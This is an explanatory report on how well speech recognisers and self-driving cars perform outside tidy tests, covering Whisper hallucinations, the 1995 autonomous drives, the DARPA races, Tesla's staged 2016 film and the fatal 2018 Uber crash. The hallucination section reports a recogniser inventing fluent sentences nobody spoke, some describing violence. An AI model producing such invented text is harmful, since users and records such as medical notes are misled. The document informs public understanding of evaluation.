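Better methods quite quickly reduced the errors on the same kind of recordings. Manohar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic modeling for Overlapping Speech Recognition*, describe a Johns Hopkins University entry with an error rate of 69.4%. For the next competition, the organisers aligned the recordings better and improved the separation of voices, and their new starting system had an error rate of 51.8%, according to *Towards a Competitive End-to-End Speech Recognition for CHiME-6 Dinner Party Transcription* (2020).

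Office meetings are easier. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025), a review of later CHiME competitions, reports that the best systems had error rates of about 11% on short meetings of four to eight people, under stricter scoring that also counts errors in who spoke and when. The teams knew what kinds of recordings to expect. On an older set of office meetings, the best published error rates were still around 20% or higher unless the system was told who spoke when. The review concludes that casual speech in difficult rooms remains hard even for combinations of many large models.

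### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, performs very well on ordinary recordings and is widely used, but it sometimes writes sentences when nobody is speaking. Koenecke and a different group of colleagues published the best-known study of this problem in 2024. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The team judged 38% of these harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied false authority.

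An invented sentence usually adds little to an average error rate, and users can miss it because it reads fluently. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused longer. Word error rate is undefined for a clip with no speech, because calculating it would require dividing by zero words, so researchers count how often a recogniser writes anything. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that a large version of Whisper produced text on 40.3% of clips without speech.

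That rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the large model on another collection, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Three newer recognisers also wrote text for 25–29% of noise-only files in tests described in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). Because the test sets differ, these figures do not show whether the problem is shrinking.

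### Accuracy in 2026

In October and November 2026, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues at a dictation company tested eleven current systems for *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), using 100 audiobook sentences, each read by a different person. An earlier project had played the sentences aloud in a room and recorded them with a distant microphone, first in quiet, then with a television on, and then with several people talking. The table gives the error rates of five of the systems.

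| System | Original recording | Distant microphone, quiet room | With television | With people talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

Most of the gap has closed for one person reading aloud across a quiet room, where the best systems make only two or three more errors per hundred words than on the original recording. With a television in the background, error rates differ widely between systems, and scores on clean speech poorly predict the differences. Zoom and AssemblyAI have the same score on clean speech, but Zoom's error rate is 21 points lower when people are talking in the background.

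When other people are talking, most of the errors are missing words, and the systems rarely transcribe the background conversation. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, and the team scored these as empty transcripts. Its error rate on the other 33 was about 40%. These results come from one room, and comparing them with human performance would require people to transcribe the same noisy recordings.

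*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of openly available models, had similar results. The team recorded 15 people reading English sentences and simulated how they would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The 15 leading models all had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4% on the original recordings. Their average error rate was 10.1% with a little background noise, 20.5% with more, and 41.3% when the noise was nearly as strong as the voice or stronger. In that noisiest condition, the smallest version of Whisper reached 137% because it kept repeating phrases and inventing sentences. Most of the team works for a company that sells room simulation, but the simulated results were within about 1.7 points of real recordings in the one office where the team could compare them.

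Results for accented speech are mixed. In the same test, 13 of the 15 readers were not native speakers of English, and the models still recognised about 95% of their words correctly at close range. But the team had discarded 26% of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations or faults, which a careful presenter would also avoid. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that the best open models had an error rate of about 38% on English spoken by 57 people with Nepali accents, compared with 2–3% on a standard set of audiobook recordings. The lower figure comes from the developers' own published scores, so differences in recording and scoring may explain some of the rise. The eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested also got between 49% and 62% of words wrong in Emirati Arabic. Some of those errors may only be spelling differences,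 since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

None of these tests repeats the 2020 comparison of Black and white Americans, so they cannot show whether that gap has closed. Conversations in the home are still difficult for recognisers. *Decoding disparities*, a study of home-care nurses talking with Black and white patients, tested Whisper and three others. The most accurate, a general service from Amazon, had an average error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. Short remarks were the hardest. In fast exchanges the service often got the words right but attributed them to the wrong speaker, which is a serious mistake in a medical record.

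The clearest progress is on whispering, which Shoebox could not handle in 1961. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems on 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. Five did almost equally well on both, with error rates of about 1–2% on whispers. But Zoom's error rate rose from 0.9% on normal speech to 25% on whispers, mostly because it left words out.

Software around the model can cause such losses too. A common remedy for invented text is to filter out silence before the audio reaches the recogniser, but the filter can misclassify whispering as silence. Whisper's error rate on the whispered readings was 11.5% when it received all the audio, and 42.9% in a set-up with a filter that dropped audio classified as silence.

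How much an error matters also depends on how people use the transcript. Cornell and colleagues used language models to summarise the office meetings, and some transcripts with more than 50% errors gave summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had about 11%. The models could apparently correct for much of what the recogniser had got wrong. The most accurate recogniser may therefore offer little advantage to someone who only wants the gist of a meeting. But a nurse who needs the exact name of a drug, or a court that needs a witness's exact words, cannot rely on a plausible reconstruction.

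## Driving across America in 1995 and the DARPA desert races

Until 2004, self-driving vehicles had no equivalent of NIST's shared tests on unseen recordings. Research teams drove their vehicles long distances on public roads and reported the share of the distance the computer had handled. The best-known drive began on 23 July 1995, when Dean Pomerleau, a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student there, set out to cross the United States in a minivan that steered itself. They called the trip "No Hands Across America".

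Jochem recalled the 1995 drive in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015). The team had built the system in about four months for under $20,000, using one camera, one computer and a Pontiac that a parts supplier had saved from being scrapped. They followed Interstate 70 from Washington, DC, to Utah, then Interstate 15 south to San Diego, about 2,850 miles. The computer only steered. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!*, the researchers worked the throttle and brake, so they decided how fast to go, how much space to leave and when to stop.

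The team made the trip to demonstrate that automatic highway driving was practical and to gather data to improve the software (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). The program had done well on local roads, and they wanted to try it on roads it had never driven.

### Finding a lane without relying on paint

Pomerleau's earlier program, ALVINN, was a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. It needed about two minutes of new training whenever the road changed appearance, and a car at 55 miles an hour covers nearly two miles in that time. Pomerleau called this delay too long in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, his patent on ALVINN's replacement, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler).

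The team explained RALPH in *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1995), a report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The program kept only a patch of road from each camera image, typically from about 20 to 70 metres ahead and 7 metres wide, roughly two lanes. It shrank the patch to a grid of 30 rows and 32 columns in which every row covered the same width of ground, so lane lines, which converge in a photograph, ran parallel in the grid.

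RALPH then tried several possible curves. A bend with a radius of 1,000 metres moves the road sideways by about 20 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, and by about 2.5 metres at 70 metres. Each column of the grid covered about 22 centimetres, so to undo that bend the program slid the nearest row by one column and the farthest by eleven. It then added up the brightness in each column. If the guess was right, a lane line fell into a single column and the total jumped sharply between that column and the next, whereas a wrong guess left the line spread across several columns. RALPH chose the curve that gave the sharpest jumps.

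The system found the van's position in the lane by comparing the 32 column totals with a set recorded when the van was centred. The shift needed to line up the two sets gave the van's distance from the centre.

Both steps can use any feature that runs along the road, such as an oil stain, the edge of the pavement or ruts in snow, so they don't need painted lines. RALPH also kept preparing a new set of totals from the road 70 to 100 metres ahead, so it could adapt to a change of surface in about two seconds. But the method gives only the road's curve and the van's position in the lane, so the driver had to deal with other vehicles, signs and junctions.

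In laboratory tests on video of real roads, RALPH's estimate of the lane centre differed from an experimenter's by 13 centimetres on average. Driving into a low sun raised the figure only to 16 centimetres. The error was smallest, at 11 centimetres, in night driving on a highway, because the lane markings stood out.

### Where RALPH lost the road

On the trip, worn paint and rain caused less trouble than one might expect. When reflections from wet pavement hid the lane markings, RALPH followed the tracks left by the vehicle in front. West of the Rocky Mountains, it stayed on course over long stretches of unpainted gravel in construction areas by using the difference between packed and loose stones. Some California freeways had reflectors instead of painted lines. These were nearly invisible by day, so RALPH followed the oil stain down the middle of the lane.

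One of RALPH's worst failures came at night on ten miles of newly paved, unpainted highway in Kansas. The program drove easily at night where there was paint, and it could handle an unpainted road by day by following the edge of the pavement. In the dark, the camera could not pick out that edge, so the program had nothing to follow. Testing night driving and unpainted roads separately would not have revealed the problem.

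RALPH had the most difficulty in city traffic, because lane markings were missing or hidden by other vehicles. The team pointed out that relatively few cars run off the road in such places. That was a fair answer for NHTSA, which wanted a device to warn drivers drifting off the road, but a poor one for a car that had to drive itself through a city. In most of the difficult situations, RALPH detected that it had lost the road and alerted the driver. This made the system much safer to test, but it depended on having a driver in the car.

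### What 98% of the miles leaves open

The team reported that RALPH tracked the road correctly for 98.2% of the trip. The remaining 1.8% was 52 to 54 miles, depending on whose totals one uses. At 60 miles an hour, that is nearly one hour out of about 48 in which the computer could not be trusted to steer.

The team compared RALPH's steering with the driver's and counted RALPH as wrong when following its advice would have changed the van's sideways acceleration by at least 0.04 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An error of that size, left uncorrected for two seconds, moves a vehicle about 80 centimetres, which is most of the gap between a minivan and the lane line. Crowe gives the same 98.2% as the share of the trip "driven autonomously". The two descriptions are consistent if the driver let RALPH steer except when it went wrong.

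RALPH's score of 98.2% is a share of miles, so it doesn't show how often the driver took over. If the lapses came in five stretches about as long as the one in Kansas, the driver took over five times, or once every 570 miles. If the Kansas stretch was the exception and the other lapses lasted a quarter of a mile each, the driver took over about 170 times, or once every 17 miles. The score would be the same in either case, but the driver could look away from the road for much longer in the first.

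Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, made a similar drive later in 1995, from Munich to Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* describes it as partly a response to the American trip. Dickmanns's car, VaMP, controlled its speed as well as its steering for more than 1,600 kilometres and reached 180 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn.

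Histories of the drive usually report about 95% automatic driving, an average of 9 kilometres between human interventions and a longest stretch of 158 kilometres without one. These figures imply about 180 interventions. If they had come at random, the longest gap would have been about 50 kilometres. The actual longest gap was three times that, so the interventions must have bunched together in difficult places. A passenger who rode only that 158-kilometre stretch would have had as much reason to think the problem solved as Karpathy had on his perfect ride in Palo Alto.

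Twenty years after both drives, the car-parts company Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. The car drove itself 99% of the time, according to Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. The article describes two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane. One per cent of the trip is about 34 miles, far more than two brief interventions would account for, so the drivers probably had control at other times too.

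| Drive | What the computer controlled | Automatic share | Left to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington to San Diego, 1995 | Steering | 98% | 52–54 miles |
| Munich to Denmark, 1995 | Steering and speed | about 95% | about 50 miles |
| San Francisco to New York, 2015 | Steering, speed and lane changes | 99% | about 34 miles |

The percentages are nearly useless for comparing the three because each team set its own task and chose its own roads. Delphi's car came twenty years after RALPH and did far more, including handling traffic circles, but its percentage was only one point higher.

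Reading lane markings remained difficult. Delphi's technology chief said the trip had taught engineers that cameras needed to read a wider variety of them. For the *Drive MN Final Report* (2023), researchers drove instrumented vehicles along a planned route of more than 1,000 miles in Minnesota and found that worn lane lines, poor contrast, roadworks, tight curves and freeway ramps could all make driver assistance switch itself off.

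Pomerleau's own forecasts were fairly cautious. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he recalled in 2015 that his team had expected fully autonomous driving to take 10 to 20 years from the trip, and he predicted that commercial vehicles were still five or ten years away. Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver within five to ten years of that prediction, though only in limited areas.

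### A route that nobody could rehearse

In 2002 DARPA, the defence agency that had paid for Harpy, announced a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, with a prize of $1 million. Unlike in the 1995 drives, no human could ride in the vehicle or steer it from a distance, and the teams learned the route only about two hours before the start. They received it as a computer file of GPS points, with a speed limit and a permitted width for each part of the course.

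The desert races were also scored much more harshly than the 1995 drive. A car that steered itself 98.2% of the way, as RALPH did, would have had trouble for only about 2.7 miles of a 150-mile race, but the first serious lapse could have ended its run.

The first DARPA Grand Challenge took place on 13 March 2004, on a 150-mile course from near Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. No vehicle finished. Sandstorm, a converted military Humvee from Carnegie Mellon, went furthest, covering 7.3 miles, less than 5% of the course, before it got stuck on an embankment. It had also come first in the qualifying round, on a mile-long obstacle course at a California racetrack, but that result gave little indication of how it would do in the desert.

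DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Of the 23 finalists, 22 went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004, and five finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, took a little over seven hours, and an insurance company's entry took seven and a half. The fifth, a truck called TerraMax, took almost 13 hours and missed the ten-hour limit. RoadTrip America describes a course with three tunnels, nine cattle guards, deep sand and a dangerous mountain pass, on a day of high winds and dust devils.

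In the nineteen months between the two races, the leading teams drove their vehicles long distances in the desert, found out what stopped them and fixed it. Stanford's team also relied heavily on machine learning. Stanley's lasers found flat patches of ground close to the car, and its software used them to learn what drivable ground looked like to the camera, which could see much further. Like RALPH, the software kept adjusting to the surface the car was on.

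The two courses were different, so some of the improvement may have come from easier terrain. The best evidence that the vehicles had improved is Sandstorm, which covered 7 miles in the first race and 132 in the second.

### What the hidden route tested

DARPA hid the route until the last moment, so teams could not tune their vehicles to a particular bend or ditch. By contrast, Google had mapped the area and proposed the route for its own driving test in Las Vegas in 2012. The desert teams could still prepare for the kind of ground they would face, and several practised in the Mojave. Carnegie Mellon's staff also spent the two hours before the start refining the planned path with satellite images and terrain data. The race therefore resembled NIST's speech tests, in which the recordings were new but came from a familiar collection. It tested whether a vehicle could cope with unfamiliar stretches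 of a familiar desert, but it did not test driving in snow or on crowded streets.

One race was also a small sample. By the rule of three, a clean run of 132 miles shows with 95% confidence only that a vehicle fails less than once every 44 miles, and even that bound is too favorable for a winner picked out after the race. If all 23 finalists had been equally good, and each had a race-ending failure at random about once every 87 miles, each would have had a 22% chance of finishing. On average five would have finished, which is the number that did. The vehicles were probably not equal, since both of Carnegie Mellon's entries finished, and the chance of that by luck alone would be about one in twenty. But the result could not show how much better the best vehicle was than the others, or whether it would finish again the next day.

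The desert terrain was difficult, but the Grand Challenge had none of the pedestrians, oncoming traffic or traffic lights found on public roads. When one robot caught up with another, DARPA officials paused a vehicle by radio to keep them apart. A vehicle that had trouble interpreting its surroundings could often slow to a crawl and lose only time, whereas doing so on a motorway might cause a crash.

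### The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added some of the traffic that the earlier races had lacked. On a closed former air base in Victorville, California, 11 finalists had to obey traffic law, merge, park, overtake and take their turn at junctions while sharing the roads with each other and with cars driven by professionals. Six finished the course. An entry from Carnegie Mellon and its partners came first, and Stanford's came second.

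The teams had a digital map of the roads before the race, including the positions of the stop lines, but received the list of places to visit only minutes before the start. This tested whether a vehicle could plan a new journey on a known network, but not whether it could find an unexpected stop sign, since the map already held the signs that mattered. DARPA also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and kept speeds to about 30 miles an hour. The human drivers were professionals told to drive sensibly, so the robots met few of the odd situations that researchers later collected for tests of rare road scenes.

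Google recruited from the leading teams when it started its self-driving project in 2009. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran the project. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning entry, was in the driver's seat in 2012 when the car stopped at the roadworks in Las Vegas.

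## Tesla's 2016 film and the ride Uber was preparing in 2018

DARPA kept its desert routes secret so that no team could rehearse them. Before Tesla filmed one of its cars driving itself in October 2016, its engineers chose the route, mapped it and practised on it.

### The film and the testimony

*Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes the nearly four-minute film, in which a Tesla drives flawlessly along side streets, a highway and a car park while the man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. The opening caption reads "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", and adds that he is doing nothing and that the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

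Tesla had just announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving, and that software updates would supply the rest. At the time, customers could use only Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

The details of the filming came out in a lawsuit. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot in use. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations, and said Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers had contributed. Huang's family sued, and in July 2022 their lawyer questioned Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, under oath. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, and the insurance trade site Claims Journal republished the article.

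Elluswamy said the team had made a three-dimensional map of a set route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during practice runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody inside, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. He answered "It does not" when asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time.

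The New York Times had reported the mapping and the fence in 2021, citing anonymous sources. Elluswamy, an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016, testified to both.

Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous driving in 2016 to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), with 168 disengagements, the state's term for a switch back to manual control, according to Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video*. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, calculates that 530 of those miles fell in October, in the days before the film came out. His figures imply slightly more disengagements, but both sources' figures work out to about one every three miles.

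Electrek describes the filmed drive as a few miles long. At the year's average disengagement rate, a car would complete five miles without a disengagement on about one attempt in five, so a team that kept repeating the route would soon record a drive without one. At the same rate, a customer driving 30 miles a day would have had to take over about nine times daily. The rate on the filmed route may have been lower by the end, since the team was improving the software for that route as it went.

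### The defence of the film

Elluswamy testified that the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system," not what customers could buy in 2016. Electrek argued in Tesla's defense that the car did drive the route by itself in an unedited take, with custom software and maps, and that Tesla never said otherwise. It also argued that the rehearsal was not a secret, since anyone could have inferred it from the 2017 state filing. Electrek added that by 2023 an ordinary customer's car with Tesla's newer software could drive the same route.

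Tesla's 2016 film was evidence that a car with those cameras could follow those roads, and later software confirmed this. Musk's "no human input at all" may also be literally true of the take Tesla published.

The caption is harder to defend. It is in the present tense and does not mention a prototype, a map or a plan. It also gives a false reason for the driver's presence. Drivers had to take control in practice runs on the same route, so the man in the seat was there for safety as well as for the law. Electrek's point that Tesla never claimed the car was using standard software is weak, because viewers had no reason to suspect that it wasn't. Tesla had just told them that every new car had the necessary hardware.

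Stumpf recounts a Bloomberg report that Musk personally oversaw the film and dictated its caption. According to the report, Musk told staff that the publicity would show what the car would be able to do, not what it could already do. If so, Tesla could have made the defence true by saying the same thing on screen. The Huang family's lawyer, Andrew McDevitt, called it "obviously misleading" to show the film without a disclaimer.

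### Courts and regulators on Tesla's marketing

California's DMV challenged later advertising that resembled the caption. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, and said its system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive autonomously when Tesla published the advertisements, and still could not in December 2025.

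In 2024 Tesla's lawyers argued that "capability" described what the cars would do after future updates, and that Tesla had told drivers to supervise the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla defended the film in a similar way. It also called the term "self-driving" aspirational and said it had a free-speech right to use it, according to WardsAuto. Tesla added that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had not objected.

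An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The judge wrote that its naming followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the judge's proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, and gave the company 60 days to change its marketing. Tesla had already renamed its main product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in time to avoid any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also sued to overturn the finding, complaining that the state had baselessly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising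 ruling*.

Private lawsuits have gone better for Tesla. Californian buyers say the company misled them about whether their cars' hardware was good enough for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let thousands of them sue together because they had probably seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website. An appeals court reversed her decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen it. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers have asked a larger panel of the same court to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

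A court in Seoul did rule on the substance, and on 29 October 2026 it rejected refund claims by 88 Tesla owners, Colliander (2026) reported in *Domstol*. The court held that the Full Self-Driving package had never promised a car that drives without human involvement, and that Tesla had already delivered some of its features. The Californian and Korean decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a name can mislead people about a product even if the contract doesn't promise what the name suggests. The DMV considered what impression the names gave the public, while the Seoul court considered what Tesla had undertaken to deliver.

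The largest award against Tesla followed a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, and his Model S ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Phoenix (2026), a Chinese news site.

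### The robotaxi launch in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The service ran on public streets, but it resembled a demonstration in several ways. Tesla invited the first riders and kept the cars to a limited part of the city. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reported about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a Tesla observer in the front seat.

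Unlike the 2016 film, videos of the launch came from people who did not work for Tesla. Within days, riders' videos showed mistakes. In one, a car signalling in a left-turn lane abandoned the turn halfway and drove into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA said it knew of the incidents and had asked Tesla for information. These clips spread because they showed mistakes, so they don't show how often the cars failed, but they do show that a fleet of a dozen cars was making basic errors on roads Tesla had selected.

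Tesla later removed the observers from some cars. In July 2026 its AI chief told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. The larger uncertainty is that Tesla decides which incidents count as notable.

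Tesla and other companies must also report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, whether or not they consider them notable. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four newly reported crashes that same month, including one classed in the filing as a remote-operator collision. Some of these cars may have had staff on board, so the crashes do not necessarily contradict the claim. In November, Motorhead (2026), a strong critic of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote staff in the latest reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*).

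Tesla started a service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in about September 2026. The cars crashed eight times in the service's first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the miles driven and the cause of each crash, that number is weak evidence of how safe the cars are. NHTSA's inquiry into crashes in glare and fog concerns the driver-assistance software in customers' cars.

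### The crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, was testing modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2018. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road away from any crossing. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

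Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile test loop about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. A detailed map recorded fixed objects such as kerbs, signs and traffic lights, but the software still had to identify a moving person and work out where she was going.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was still well to the left of its lane. The car could have stopped comfortably in that time. The table shows how the software classified her.

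| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
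| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would continue. It predicted an object's path by combining the object's earlier positions with a "goal" typical of that kind of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of following the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

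Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction or speed, so after each change the software treated the moving woman as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed she was following the lane and predicted that she would move along the road, not across it. The sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds, but each prediction used only the positions recorded since the latest change.

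The software could use a person's observed speed to predict their path across the road if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, so it might have predicted Herzberg's path if it had classified her correctly. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the design, which did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

Pedestrians were not unusual there. The city later counted 66 in one day on that stretch, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs telling people not to cross. A person planning tests would easily think of someone crossing there, but it was still an edge case for the software because nobody had provided for it.

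### The second in which the car did not brake

The software did not detect that the car was on a collision course until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not warn the operator when it began.

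If the danger remained after the one-second delay, Uber's software braked only if braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

When the one-second suppression period began, the car was doing 43 miles an hour and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, braking at that rate would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly. By the end of the suppression period, it had covered another 19 metres and had under 4 left. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

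Better prediction would have prevented the emergency. The software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. Even within Uber's own limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during its tests, which showed that the conflict could be resolved.

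That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began about six seconds before impact and ended one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

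Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB found that this had put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The finding fits Pratt's warning that drivers who are rarely needed stop being ready. The operator had last taken control more than 19 minutes before the crash.

Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and braked to reduce the force of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that the engineers repaired one kind of failure, but it is weak evidence of general improvement because they already knew the case they were fixing.

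### The ride for the new chief executive

Uber's self-driving unit was preparing to take the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for a ride around April 2018. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that the unit was struggling to meet its internal goals and that staff were anxious about the ride. Matousek writes in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*, a summary of the report, that some staff also worried about the cut to one operator per car.

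Matousek and Bort later reported in Business Insider's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber had turned off emergency braking features partly to impress Khosrowshahi. They cited unnamed employees and documents they had seen. In one document, from November 2017, engineers were asked to think about "rider experience metrics", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2018). The software developer Brad Templeton, in 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, summarised the reported instruction as no more than one mistake per demonstration, such as braking for something that wasn't there.

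The NTSB documented the one-second delay, the limit on braking and the switching off of Volvo's system. It also recorded Uber's reason for the delay, a concern that false alarms would cause unnecessary and extreme manoeuvres. The link to Khosrowshahi's ride is less well supported. It comes from reporters' unnamed sources and documents the reporters describe, and the NTSB's finding of probable cause does not mention it.

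The two explanations are compatible, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may injure its passengers or be hit from behind, and could also give a chief executive a poor impression. The public evidence does not establish whether Uber would have chosen the same delay without the ride.

The evidence that people inside Uber saw risks is firmer. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager in the self-driving unit e-mailed executives with safety concerns days before the crash. The e-mail supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber's safety culture, but it doesn't show why the engineers set the braking as they did.

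### Hiding failures and tuning them out

Templeton explains that a car's sensors constantly detect things that might be obstacles, many of them harmless. The car cannot brake for all of them, so engineers set a confidence threshold that a detection must meet before the software acts. Raising that threshold makes the ride smoother, but the car then reacts later, or not at all, to some real dangers.

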